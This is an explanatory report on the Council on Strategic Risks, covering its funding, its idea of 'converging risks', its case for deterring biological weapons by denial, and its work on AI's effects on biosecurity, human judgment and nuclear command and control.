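# The Council on Strategic Risks: its publications on AI, biological weapons, nuclear weapons and climate security

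## What the Council on Strategic Risks is and what it publishes

The Council on Strategic Risks is a nonprofit security policy institute in Washington, D.C. It works on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Its central idea is that some of these dangers make one another worse, so a government that assigns each to a separate office is likely to misjudge them. The Council writes mainly for US officials and their staff, and publishes short policy papers called briefers, longer reports and a newsletter.

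### Origins and institutes

Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell founded the Center for Climate and Security in 2010 and set up the Council on Strategic Risks as its parent organization in 2017. They ran the Council together until January 2020, when Christine Parthemore became chief executive. Mallory Stewart, a former State Department official, now holds that post.

The Council has three institutes. The Center for Climate and Security, led by Erin Sikorsky, studies how a warming climate affects armed forces and political stability. It publishes the World Climate and Security Report and administers the International Military Council on Climate and Security, a network of senior officers that, by its own account, was announced in The Hague in February 2019. The Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons, led by Parthemore, covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and houses the Council's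 campaign against biological weapons. The Converging Risks Lab, led by Caroline Baxter, studies dangers that span the other two institutes' fields. Its earlier subjects included the loss of ecosystems, the topic of a report that the Wildlife Conservation Society publicized in *Top Security Experts Identify Ecological Disruption as a Major Security Threat*. The Lab now leads the Council's work on AI and national security.

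### Who pays for it

The Council gets almost all of its income from contributions, which made up 98.8% of the total in 2023, according to ProPublica's *Council On Strategic Risks*, a digest of its tax filings. Income grew from $755,018 in 2018 to $4.95 million in 2022, then fell to $3.74 million in 2023. The Council spent $5.27 million in 2023, about 64% of it on salaries, and drew on its reserves to cover the difference. For 2024, Impala's *The Council on Strategic Risks*, a profile for grantmakers, lists income of $6.5 million and spending of $5.4 million.

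The largest known donor is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Council on Strategic Risks* lists six grants worth about $12.4 million, all categorized under biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Open Philanthropy intended the largest, $6.53 million over three years, for general operations as well as biosecurity fellowships and policy work. The six grants equal roughly half of the Council's total income from 2018 through 2024, which was about $23.5 million, though the comparison is loose because multi-year grants don't match tax years exactly. Impala states that no single funder supplies half or more of the Council's revenue. This appears to conflict with Impala's own figure for the largest grant of 2024, over $6.7 million, which is more than the Council's total reported income for that year.

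Smaller donors mostly support the climate and nuclear work. Grantable's *The Council on Strategic Risks*, which draws on funders' tax filings, lists $825,000 from the V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation for a project on ecological security and $440,000 from the Environmental Defense Fund. The MacArthur Foundation's *Council on Strategic Risks* lists three grants totaling $998,592 between 2018 and 2021. None of these records lists AI as the purpose of a grant.

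The public record of the Council's donors has large gaps. US charities may withhold donors' names from the public copy of their tax returns, so outsiders have to compile the list from funders' own grant records. Several million dollars of the Council's income since 2018 has no publicly named source. Grantable ranks V. Kann Rasmussen as the Council's top funder only because its data leave out Open Philanthropy.

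### What "converging risks" means

The Council uses "converging risks" to mean separate dangers that interact, so that together they do more harm, or different harm, than each would alone. In *Unprecedented risks, unprecedented foresight*, Werrell and Femia describe the organization's special interest as "the ways in which these risks intersect and exacerbate one another." Because the risks must exacerbate one another, the term doesn't cover two dangers that merely occur in the same place, or a danger that simply causes another.

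One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine removing one of the dangers. For example, a country might have both an insurgency and a nuclear power plant on a coast that floods.

- If the insurgents operate far from the plant and the flooding never affects them, the two dangers coincide. End the floods and the insurgency is exactly as dangerous as before.
- If a flood knocks out the plant's cooling and the core melts, the flood caused the accident. Without the flood there is no accident.
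- If the insurgents already want to attack the plant, and a flood draws its guards away to rescue work, the dangers converge. Without the flood the insurgents are still there, but they face a full guard.

In the last case, the two dangers have separate origins, and if either were removed, the other would remain in a milder form. Real convergences usually also contain some causal links, such as the one here from the flood to the missing guards. Even so, by this test the Council has to show that the second danger is measurably worse because the first is present.

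### The first case: climate change and nuclear risk

The Council's founders and staff first developed the idea in detail by applying it to climate change and nuclear affairs. The Center for Climate and Security opened a program on the subject in 2016 and then assembled a Working Group on Climate, Nuclear, and Security Affairs. Parthemore chaired it with Janne Nolan, a scholar of nuclear policy. Nolan had founded the Nuclear Security Working Group, a network that the Center credits with inspiring much of the Council's work.

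The group had 24 named members, including retired generals and admirals, diplomats, journalists and the head of a nuclear fuel company. They met for two days in Virginia in May 2017. The MacArthur Foundation paid for the project, and one of its program officers was a member. *A Framework for Understanding and Managing the Intersection of Climate Change* (Parthemore and Nolan, 2017) set out the results that November. The group was designed to include differing views on nuclear energy, and it took no common position on the subject. But the members broadly agreed that nuclear war and catastrophic climate change were two of the greatest risks of the century, and that events were combining in ways that could make both more likely.

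Of the several pathways in their account, the most concrete leads from climate policy to suspicion about weapons. A country that wants to cut its emissions, or to replace hydropower weakened by drought, builds reactors. Reactors bring engineers and sometimes fuel plants that could also serve a weapons program, a capacity specialists call nuclear latency. Neighbors can't be sure of the motive, and some may begin to keep open the option of building weapons themselves. Ten countries listed nuclear power in the climate plans they filed for the 2015 Paris agreement. Saudi Arabia left its nuclear plans out of its Paris commitments but publicly tied those plans to the nuclear deal with Iran, which made others doubt that it wanted reactors mainly for electricity or the climate.

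Drought, disease and mass displacement can also use up so much of a state's money and attention that it can no longer keep a nuclear site safe in an emergency or protect it from attack. Extreme heat and floods can force reactors to shut down in countries that are already short of electricity, which adds to public anger. Parthemore and Nolan give the example of Nigeria, which was planning a nuclear program while fighting the militant group Boko Haram and coping with long droughts. They wrote that such pressures can become "more massive problems than the sum of their parts" when they occur together.

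The most serious pathway leads to war. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, share river systems and exchange fire across the line that divides Kashmir. Less reliable water makes their dispute there harder to settle, and a crisis could escalate through misperception without either side intending it. The group therefore generally agreed that South Asia should be a top priority. It also named the Middle East, the South China Sea, and Central and North Africa as regions to watch.

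Nuclear risk can also add to climate risk. If fear of proliferation keeps countries from building reactors, they may burn fossil fuels for longer and warm the planet further. Some members imagined a more extreme case, in which resistance to nuclear power leads a large country such as Russia, China or India to declare that deliberately altering the climate is the only option left.

The evidence for these pathways is uneven. The Saudi episode is a specific past event that shows the mechanism at work. Nigeria had no power reactor, so that example is a forecast. The Kashmir argument rests largely on expert judgment, including a 2016 article by the physicist Zia Mian. Parthemore and Nolan conceded that the causal mechanisms between warming and nuclear war are not well understood, and that in some of their crisis regions the link might be geographic rather than causal.

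In 2017 the working group asked for realistic scenarios and games to test which policies calm or inflame a crisis region, and for better communication with the public and policymakers. The Center for Climate and Security's *Amidst Growing Nuclear and Climate Threats* (2018) went further, calling for more support for the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, and for putting climate change and nuclear safety on the agenda of US strategic talks with China and India. It also recommended protecting the monitoring and modeling work of the US national laboratories. Parthemore suggested that AI could help experts see how the trends combine. *The Climate-Nuclear Nexus* (Scheffran, Burroughs and colleagues, 2015) had explored the links between the two subjects two years before the working group met, though the center called its 2018 papers a "first-ever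 step" toward reducing these combined threats.

### Can "convergence" join any two problems?

An obvious objection is that any two issues are connected if one looks hard enough, so a claim of convergence is easy to make. Parts of the working group's report are open to this objection. For example, it lists as connections that climate science and nuclear science share a history and that many religious groups campaign on both issues, which is true but doesn't make a reactor or a missile more dangerous.

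The group's defense was that complex systems don't behave linearly. CNAS's *Stability at Stake* (2018), one of the group's briefers, held that there are "no linear, predictable pathways" to catastrophe in either field. This is a reasonable warning against false precision, but it makes the theory harder to test, because no particular outcome can count against a theory that predicts no particular pathway. Parthemore and Nolan nonetheless wrote that their framework "proved" that climate, nuclear and security events were combining in discernible patterns. A two-day discussion among experts can't confirm such a hypothesis, though it can produce good ones.

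To meet the objection, anyone claiming convergence has to name the steps by which one danger worsens the other and show that harm is greater or more likely where both dangers are present than in similar places with only one. For the weak-government pathway, that would mean comparing security lapses at nuclear sites in countries under severe climate stress with lapses at sites in comparable countries without it, a comparison the working group did not make.

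The claim should also change what a government does, and the 2018 recommendations differ in how well they meet this standard. More money for the International Atomic Energy Agency makes sense whether or not climate change worsens nuclear risk, so we would learn little about convergence if a government acted on that recommendation. Adding climate change and nuclear safety together to the talks with India depends much more directly on the idea that the two interact.

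### The briefer as a form

A briefer is a short paper on one policy question, written for an official to read quickly and act on. The Center for Climate and Security published numbered briefers before the Council existed. Number 29, from May 2017, introduced the climate and nuclear program. Number 38, from that August, named four authors, while other briefers, such as the working group's, come from a group.

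One example of the form is "Confronting Systemic Security Risks," which the Council released on October 20, 2020, two weeks before the presidential election. The paper is four pages long and sorts its proposals by deadline, some for a new administration's first 100 days and others for its first year, according to PreventionWeb's *Confronting systemic security risks* (2020). According to the Center for Climate and Security's *The Council on Strategic Risks Offers Recommendations for the Next U.S. Administration* (2020), it summarized ideas from a range of the Council's recent research on biological, climate and nuclear threats. That announcement presented the paper as the Council's own work, quoted four of its staff, and credited no outside reviewers.

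The briefer covers three large subjects in four pages, which leaves little room for evidence, so a skeptical reader has to go to the longer reports to find out whether a proposal is sound. Its most distinctive proposal was a single White House strategy for confronting strategic security risks, which would have brought planning for all three threats into one process across the government. The idea of convergence supports this proposal, since the case for one strategy over three is strongest if the threats really do interact. At the launch, John Conger, who then directed the climate center, made a related argument that threats of this kind amplify traditional security challenges rather than replace them.

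Readers can also learn of new papers by email, either from the Council's newsletter or by subscribing to notices of new posts on the climate center's site. There are no public readership figures, so outsiders can't tell how many subscribers are officials or how many of them read the emails.

### How to tell whether the papers matter

The strongest evidence of influence would be a government document that adopts one of the Council's proposals and cites the Council. For the 2020 briefer, that would be a White House strategy that plans for biological, climate and nuclear threats together and refers to the Council's work. Separate strategies for each threat would be weak evidence, because administrations were writing those before the Council existed.

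A government text that makes the same proposal without credit is weaker evidence. Officials often use ideas without naming their source, so a missing citation doesn't rule out influence. But most policy ideas have many advocates. If Washington had raised its support for the International Atomic Energy Agency after 2018, the working group and many arms control organizations could all have pointed to their own recommendations. The evidence is stronger if the government's text appears soon after the Council's paper and shares unusual wording or an unusual combination of measures with it.

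The movement of people between the Council and government is the weakest evidence, although there is plenty of it. Mallory Stewart was senior director for arms control at the National Security Council from January 2021, then assistant secretary of state from April 2022 until January 2025, and afterwards executive vice president of the Council on Strategic Risks, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Mallory Stewart*. By September 2026 she was its chief executive, as the Foreign Policy Association's *America’s Strategic Risks* shows. Sikorsky led the US intelligence community's analysis of climate security at the National Intelligence Council, according to Just Security's *Erin Sikorsky*. Parthemore had worked at the Defense Department earlier in her career, according to the Center for Climate and Security's *Christine Parthemore Chosen as New CEO of the Council on Strategic Risks* (2020).

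These careers suggest that the Council's leaders know how agencies make decisions and whom to call. They don't show that anyone in government took the Council's advice, since all three people moved from government to the Council. Moves from the Council into government are more telling. In 2022, two board members left for posts in the Biden administration. Rachel Jacobson became an assistant secretary of the Army, and Rear Admiral Ann Phillips became head of the Maritime Administration. To show that the Council's advice was taken, one would still need to find a decision that either of them made along lines the Council had already proposed.

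## Making biological weapons obsolete

The Council's main proposal on biological weapons is to defend against them so well that nobody would bother to build them. If a government can spot an outbreak early, identify the cause and protect people before many of them fall ill, an attacker gains little by starting one. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by threat of punishment. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs from 2009 to 2014, is a leading advocate of this approach. In *Andy Weber on rendering bioweapons obsolete* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a podcast interview, he said we can "take the whole class of biological weapons off the table."

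### The 2019 workshop

The Council set out the idea with Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also works on biodefense. The two organizations held a one-day workshop on August 27, 2019. *A Summary of Workshop Discussions* (Singh, Parthemore and Weber, 2019) lists 33 participants, ten of them from Sandia. The others included Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist who helped invent the gene-editing tool CRISPR; Robert Kadlec, then the health department's assistant secretary for preparedness and response; and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy, which later became the Council's largest known donor. The organizers did not seek a consensus and attributed no opinion to any individual.

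The technology session dealt mostly with gene editing and synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for new purposes. The group expected that within 10 to 15 years scientists would be able to make any change they wanted to a genome. The main limit in 2019 was that scientists often didn't know which changes would produce which effects. The group also noted that the means of delivering a biological weapon might improve more slowly than the tools for making one.

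Many participants were excited about using AI to develop drugs, especially ones that work against a broad range of viruses or bacteria. One also suggested that AI could help tell a natural outbreak from an attack. These uses depend on large datasets, and many participants wanted the United States to lead the world in opening biological data to researchers. They said less about how AI might help an attacker, but noted that automation lets less skilled people work more effectively. In their own conclusions, Singh, Parthemore and Weber warned that biotechnology combined with AI and other fields could create risks "that we have not encountered before."

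The group mainly wanted the government to sustain its efforts. Washington had paid for vaccine factories, but several had since closed or come under foreign ownership. Participants therefore discussed how to maintain production capacity between emergencies, for example with government laboratories that companies could use in normal times. They also suggested faster clinical trials during outbreaks, steadier research funding and better protection of American intellectual property. A national "moonshot" to make biological weapons obsolete would combine these measures.

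### Four premises

The argument works only if four things are true:

- Attackers want biological weapons for the harm they expect to do with them.
- Fast detection, diagnosis and treatment can greatly reduce that harm.
- Attackers will notice the defenses and give up.
- New technology helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers.

The Council's publications rely on all four, but don't defend them equally well. *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons* (Parthemore and Weber, 2021) assumes that attackers want mass damage, so preventing the damage removes the reason to attack. This fits a terrorist group seeking mass casualties. But according to the workshop summary, rival states might choose biological weapons for their stealth and keep an attack small enough to avoid a strong response. Weber said in his interview that Iraq kept hinting it had a biological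 weapons program after the United Nations had shut it down, in order to deter its neighbors. Better vaccines would weaken such a bluff, but they would do little against a small covert attack that didn't depend on an epidemic.

The claim that defenses can reduce harm has the most evidence, because COVID-19 tested many of the tools. There is much less evidence that attackers will notice the defenses and give up. Parthemore and Weber's example is Able Response, a series of exercises that the United States and South Korea ran between 2011 and 2015 to show North Korea that a biological attack would fail. The exercises may have made an attack less tempting, but they evidently didn't persuade North Korea to abandon its weapons, since Weber said in 2021 that the country still had an advanced program.

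An attacker will also judge a defense by how well it has performed, and the United States performed badly against COVID-19 despite having much of the technology it needed. Parthemore and Weber concede that their strategy will be credible only if Americans and their leaders unite against biological threats, a demanding condition that scientific research cannot meet.

The workshop organizers didn't claim that the balance between attack and defense favored defenders. They described technology as a source of both surprises and solutions, and recommended that a later workshop study the two separately. Weber told Wiblin that the threat is probably greater now than during the Cold War, because the tools for altering pathogens have become easier to use and more precise. He still thinks defenders can get ahead if governments pay for the defenses.

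### From first sample to vaccine

Suppose someone releases an unknown respiratory virus in a large city. The first patients seem to have flu. Under many of the reporting systems the Council reviewed in 2021, officials would not hear about these patients until weeks after a doctor diagnosed them, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

Pathogen early warning is meant to cut this delay. Laboratories continuously collect samples from hospitals, wastewater and busy transport hubs, and sequence all the genetic material in them, a method called metagenomic sequencing. An unfamiliar sequence that turns up in several places raises the alarm, even if nobody yet suspects a new disease. Weber said sequencing could check a patient for 300 known pathogens within 24 hours and also reveal an unknown one. He imagined that people would eventually get the same information at home by breathing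 into a tube each morning.

Earlier warning matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, a warning that comes 20 days sooner comes four doublings sooner, so the response begins with one-sixteenth as many cases. Health workers might face 160 infected people instead of 2,560, which would give them a much better chance of tracing everyone exposed.

The next step is to develop a test, which South Korea did for COVID-19 in two weeks, according to Parthemore and Weber. Vaccine design can be just as quick. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna had a prototype vaccine within days. Moderna used messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make one of the virus's proteins, so the same production process can work for many diseases once the sequence is known. The company sent doses for clinical trials in just over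 a month. Discovery, testing and approval took about 11 months in all, compared with the usual decade or more.

Most of that time went to trials and approval, which early warning and fast sequencing do little to shorten. Weber hoped that defenders would eventually have a countermeasure to an unknown pathogen within "days — or a month at the most." He expected the next vaccine to come faster now that the messenger RNA method has been through full trials. But it would still need some testing in people, and factories would have to make the doses. For the first few months, the city in this example would depend on early warning, tests, protective equipment and isolation.

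Anthrax is a different problem because it doesn't spread from person to person. By the time anyone detects a large release, most of the victims have already inhaled the spores, and a vaccine designed afterward would come too late for them. Parthemore and Weber propose vaccinating widely in advance, storing antibiotics close to where people will need them, and planning how to distribute them quickly.

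### The Council's work since the pandemic

In August 2020 the Council and Sandia held another meeting to compare experiences of the pandemic. They published the results in February 2021 as "Critical Steps in Preventing Future Pandemics," which covers natural and deliberate outbreaks together, according to the announcement in YubaNet (2021). After the first workshop, the organizers had worried that discussion always drifts toward natural disease, and had recommended that the next meeting deal only with man-made threats.

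To carry out the strategy, a Council report that April called for more funding for the Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program, which develops vaccines, detectors and protective gear for the armed forces. The program's funding had fallen from a peak of $2.2 billion in 2006 to less than $1.4 billion, according to Defense News' *After COVID, are billions in biodefense needed to deter adversaries* (2021). The Council wanted at least $2 billion the following year and, later, $6.5 billion to $7 billion annually. It also asked for annual response drills and for detectors that can identify any pathogen from its genetic material. Parthemore argued that public exercises can deter adversaries the way military maneuvers do.

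The most detailed follow-up is the Council on Strategic Risks' *Toward a Global Pathogen Early Warning System*, published in July 2021. Staff from the engineering company Jacobs took part, according to Jacobs' *Global pathogen early warning system critical, report says*. The main gaps it identified, according to HSToday, were as much institutional as technological. Some regions report disease far less consistently than others. Countries don't always share data promptly, and their systems often can't combine what they do share. Laboratories often fail to identify a new pathogen until it has spread widely.

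The report therefore recommended common data standards, diplomacy to build trust, and more sequencing at high-risk sites, such as places where diseases often pass from animals to people. It also advised tying early warning to needs that outlast a pandemic, such as trade. This is sensible because biodefense funding often collapses after an emergency.

The Council also trains people through its funded Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons Programs, which doesn't require fellows to move to Washington. The Hertz Foundation describes the fellowship as non-resident, lasting up to a year and open to early- and mid-career professionals. Open Philanthropy gave $2.05 million over two years to expand the fellowship, support research and start a policy program. Snyder-Beattie, who had attended the 2019 workshop, investigated the grant.

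The Council's recent writing on AI and biology is harder to find. In 2021 Parthemore and Weber briefly mentioned that AI makes genetic sequencing more useful for early warning. In 2026 the Council offered a biodefense course for mid-career professionals, and the listing, *Fellowship, Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp (2026)*, includes an understanding of AI governance among the relevant skills. Neither updates the Council's argument to account for AI models that can give expert advice on biology.

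### Would attackers give up?

The workshop participants disagreed about whether a good defense is enough to deter an attack. Some thought it was, but others replied that attackers may not reason logically, or may use a biological weapon in desperation even if it is unlikely to work. Defense has an advantage over the threat of punishment because it still saves lives if it fails to deter. It may also deter attackers who can't be identified, although some participants thought that identifying the culprit would remain essential for deterring states.

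Attackers can adapt, too. Wiblin asked Weber what would stop someone from releasing a disease in a poor country that lacks the new technology and letting it spread from there. Weber answered that the same defenses should be built everywhere, which is a much larger project than protecting the United States. Workshop participants also feared that an attacker would spread disinformation to turn people against a vaccine. That is easy to imagine after COVID-19, and faster sequencing wouldn't help against it.

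A more basic challenge is that states may not want these weapons much. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) disputes the common view that scientific advances will push states into new programs. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries with organized programs since 1900, and at most ten at once, in the late 1970s. Most programs employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. The US government now attributes programs to Russia and North Korea and has concerns about Iran and China. Even if all four have programs, that is few by historical standards, despite decades of progress in biology.

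Cross and Carus think the main reason is that biological weapons have little military use. This partly supports the Council, since if states reject ineffective weapons, making biological weapons less effective should help. But it also suggests that large attacks by states were already unlikely. Cross and Carus consider assassination, sabotage and attacks on a country's economy more plausible, and a defense built to stop mass casualties would do less to discourage those.

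The Council's April 2021 report warned that America's failures during the pandemic might tempt other countries to keep open the option of making biological weapons. Cross and Carus believe that COVID-19 put governments off, because it showed that nobody can control where a contagious disease spreads. Neither side has direct evidence of what governments concluded. The small number of known programs supports Cross and Carus only weakly because, as they stress, intelligence agencies can rarely detect a small covert program. US intelligence badly underestimated even the Soviet program, which employed tens of thousands of people.

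### AI and the balance between attack and defense

The evidence that AI can help an attacker has grown since the Council made its case. Language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). Biologists with doctorates did meaningfully better at weapons-relevant tasks with AI assistance, and the effect grew with each generation of models, according to research by the AI company Anthropic that Wiblin (2026) reported in an interview with the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange.

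Safeguards on AI tools are uneven. In 2025 the major developers added protections to their language models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But only 3% of 375 specialized biological AI tools had any safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a digest of the international report of that name.

Cross and Carus were more skeptical in 2025. They called AI's effect on the threat from less skilled people "untested and unproven," and pointed out that anyone developing a weapon still has to do physical experiments, which AI advice doesn't replace. The need for lab work remains a serious obstacle. Studies that measure performance on selected tasks don't show that anyone could complete a weapon.

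AI helps defenders as well. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis, drug development and tracing the origin of an outbreak. But AI mostly speeds up analysis and design, and Moderna needed only days to design its COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, while trials and approval took much longer. For attackers, a lack of expertise has been one of the main obstacles, and AI models provide expertise. So AI may help attackers more than defenders unless governments also speed up trials and pay for surveillance and factories. The premise about technology now looks like the weakest of the four.

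### Denial and resilience

*Deterrence by Resilience*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, calls deterrence by denial and punishment "increasingly insufficient" because AI and cheaper biotechnology give more people access to dangerous capabilities. It proposes "deterrence by resilience," which would reduce an adversary's confidence that an attack will succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage.

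This is close to what the Council means by denial. Both strategies rely on early detection and rapid treatment to persuade attackers that they will fail. But the Belfer Center's proposal is broader. It would regulate advanced AI models and automated laboratories, require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, and build a national capability to trace an outbreak to its source. It also covers drug supply chains and long-term recovery. Parthemore and Weber mentioned restricting access to dangerous materials only in passing.

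The added emphasis on prevention makes sense if AI is increasing the number of possible attackers. A state may study its enemy's defenses and decide against an attack, but a small group that wants to cause fear may not care how well the defenses work. Blocking such a group's access to the materials is safer than relying on deterrence.

### How far US policy has followed

The 2022 National Biodefense Strategy came a year after the main proposals of the Council on Strategic Risks. In December 2023, the Council's *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* welcomed progress in US strategies and policies, including a requirement for annual exercises and the start of a shift toward "pathogen-agnostic" methods, which look for any pathogen instead of those on a list. The Council had asked for both in April 2021, but there is no evidence that it deserves credit for them. The National Academies, which advise the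 US government on science, had already recommended in 2018 that the government move beyond lists of known agents.

Parthemore and Weber had asked for the Pentagon's first Biodefense Posture Review, released in August 2023, to adopt deterrence by denial. The review was already under way when they wrote, so their article can't be the reason the Pentagon undertook it, but it could have influenced the contents. The review calls for better early warning and faster responses, according to MilitarySpot's *DOD Calls for Total Force Focus on Emerging Biothreats*, and it created an internal Biodefense Council to coordinate the work. Defense One's *As DOD steps up response to bioweapon threat, China plays complicated role* (2023) described the effort as partly a way to deter countries such as China from pursuing biological weapons. But the Pentagon also stressed that troops must be able to fight through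 a biological attack, the older goal that Parthemore and Weber wanted to go beyond.

Budgets offer less support. Parthemore and Weber noted that the Biden administration's first defense budget cut the Biological Threat Reduction Program, which works with foreign laboratories, by nearly 45%. By 2023 the administration had changed direction and linked the posture review to a request for $812 million, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Newly Released Biodefense Posture Review*. The Council wanted far more, $6.5 billion to $7 billion for a single program, though the figures aren't directly comparable. The early warning system also remains unfinished. In August 2026 the Belfer Center was still recommending that the United States establish a nationwide one.

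The closest match in language came in March 2026, when the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency helped launch the National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), which the agency had sponsored. Tune (2026) reported in *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework* that officials at the launch discussed a "denial defense" that would convince adversaries that biological weapons can't give them any strategic advantage. The keynote speaker was Kadlec, who had led the session on solutions at the 2019 workshop and was by then the assistant secretary responsible for biological defense policy.

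Kadlec's presence at both events shows that a senior official knew the Council's idea well, but not that he got it from the Council. He had a long career in biodefense before the workshop, and strategists were already distinguishing denial from punishment in the 1960s, as the defense publication War on the Rocks notes. His speech also leaned toward punishment. He said that anyone who uses biological weapons "will regret their choice," and the framework includes identifying attackers and holding them accountable. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026), written for the university, calls denial insufficient by itself. The Pentagon has come to share much of the Council's approach, but it treats denial as only one part of deterrence.

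## AI, human judgment and nuclear weapons

The Council's fullest argument about AI in national security is Caroline Baxter's 2025 article in Just Security, *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*. Baxter, director of the Converging Risks Lab, thinks that regular use of generative AI (chatbots and similar tools that produce text on request) may weaken the critical thinking that security officials depend on. If she is right, the problem extends to nuclear weapons, because the main safeguard governments have offered there is a promise to keep a human in charge.

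### Does AI weaken judgment?

Baxter oversaw policy on military education and training at the Pentagon from 2021 to 2024, according to Just Security's *Caroline Baxter*. She recalls days with as many as 13 meetings, when she often had time to read the papers only on the walk to the room. She coped by drawing on about 25 years of experience. Her successors may have had less practice at solving hard problems on their own, since they will have used AI at every stage from kindergarten to their first job.

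Baxter relies on three studies. The first found that generative AI shifts people's effort from gathering and analyzing information to checking and assembling its output. Office workers had more trouble recognizing when a task needed critical thinking, especially if they trusted the tool or thought the task unimportant. The researchers warned that people who hand over all the easy tasks get no practice for the hard ones. In the second study, which had not been peer reviewed, people who wrote with AI help showed weaker connections between key brain regions than when they wrote alone. The third found that continuous exposure to AI might "deskill" endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera.

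Baxter doesn't give the size or length of any of these studies, and each supports less than she concludes from it. Weaker brain connectivity during assisted writing may only mean that the writer is doing less work then. It doesn't show that the ability is gone once the help is taken away. Baxter presents the warning about lost practice as the researchers' argument, not as a decline they measured. The endoscopy study comes closest to her point because it concerns trained professionals, but none of the three tested security staff. A direct test would have analysts work with AI for several months, then give them and a comparison group the same problem to solve without it.

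The first study also suggests that the effect depends on how people use the tool, since it was strongest among those who trusted the tool. An analyst who writes a judgment first and then asks a chatbot to find faults in it might lose very little, though Baxter cites no evidence on this. There is also a benefit, because an official with 13 meetings and no time to read may well decide better with an AI summary than with nothing.

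Baxter accepts that AI has such benefits, so she proposes limiting its use rather than banning it. Schools would teach a standard curriculum in AI literacy. Officials and employers would decide where AI should play a role and, more importantly, where it shouldn't. They would also work out which skills people can safely give up, which she thinks may be the hardest step. Policymakers would govern how the tools develop and spread. She insists that people keep the skill of critical thinking, but doesn't say which skills they can give up. An agency would need more specific guidance, because summarizing and drafting are obvious tasks to give a chatbot but are also how many junior analysts learn to think.

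Kevin Cutright, a retired Army officer who taught philosophy at West Point, works on the same question at the Council. He studies the benefits and risks of generative AI for thinking, and holds that AI should most often "support, not supplant, human judgment," according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. He argued in earlier academic work that empathy strengthens critical reasoning and is essential to sound judgment under pressure. If he is right, that may be a reason to keep people involved even where AI is the better analyst, because someone in a crisis has to understand how the other side sees it.

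### Training officials for advanced AI

The Converging Risks Lab also runs the AGI and National Security Convergence Project with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. The project aims to prepare decision-makers for the dangers of such systems while making the most of their potential benefits, according to *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*, MyCVCreator's repost of the call for applications.

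The project's fellowship was due to run from November 2025 to July 2026. Applicants had to be US citizens, and the Lab wanted people with roughly ten or more years of experience in fields such as arms control, diplomacy or counterterrorism. They didn't need prior knowledge of AI. The program consisted of six 90-minute classes, two scenario exercises and a day of matrix games, which are wargames in which players argue over what their moves would achieve. Players were to explore how a conflict might escalate once armed forces had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The call for applications mentions no report, and no results seem to be public, so any influence so far has probably come through the people who attended.

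The Council and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab offer another fellowship, on AI and nuclear security, which does aim at publication. It lasts ten months and pairs an AI specialist with a nuclear specialist to write a report together. *Converging Risks*, a May 2026 report on AI and global security by the Federation of American Scientists, also came out of a partnership with the Future of Life Institute, but it is not a Council publication.

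### From a warning to a presidential decision

Nuclear command, control and communications covers the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 parts of this system.

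If an American satellite detects what looks like a missile launch, computers combine its data with radar readings. Officers use this data, along with intelligence about what the other country has been doing and why, to assess whether the attack is real. Commanders then give the president options. If the president orders a launch, the order passes down a human chain of command that is supposed to confirm it is authentic. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Hypersonic weapons that maneuver around sensors could reduce that to less than ten minutes.

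AI could be used at almost any of these points, whether to merge the sensor data, summarize the intelligence or draft the president's options. An incident in November 1979 shows the risk of using it on sensor data. A training tape somehow ended up in a working US warning computer and set off a false alarm, and someone had to look beyond the data to recognize the mistake. An AI judging the sensor data would almost certainly have classified it as a real attack, Herbert Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, because a realistic training tape supplies the same data as a real attack.

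The right response to an alarm depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand, and that estimate comes from analysts and advisers who may work far outside the nuclear system. A hypothetical warning system catches every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, about 100 of every 101 alarms will be false, and officers should doubt the alarm. If a crisis has raised the chance to one in 1,000, about ten of every 11 alarms will be real.

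Shanahan worries most about AI that reaches nuclear decisions through people such as analysts. An analyst might use a language model for an ordinary assessment that then feeds into nuclear planning with no note that AI was used, so leaders would not know it had shaped their view of the crisis. People also tend to trust machines too much, a tendency called automation bias, and time pressure and stress make this more dangerous. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

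Human operators do not always prevent such errors. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that US Patriot air defense systems shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though people were in the loop.

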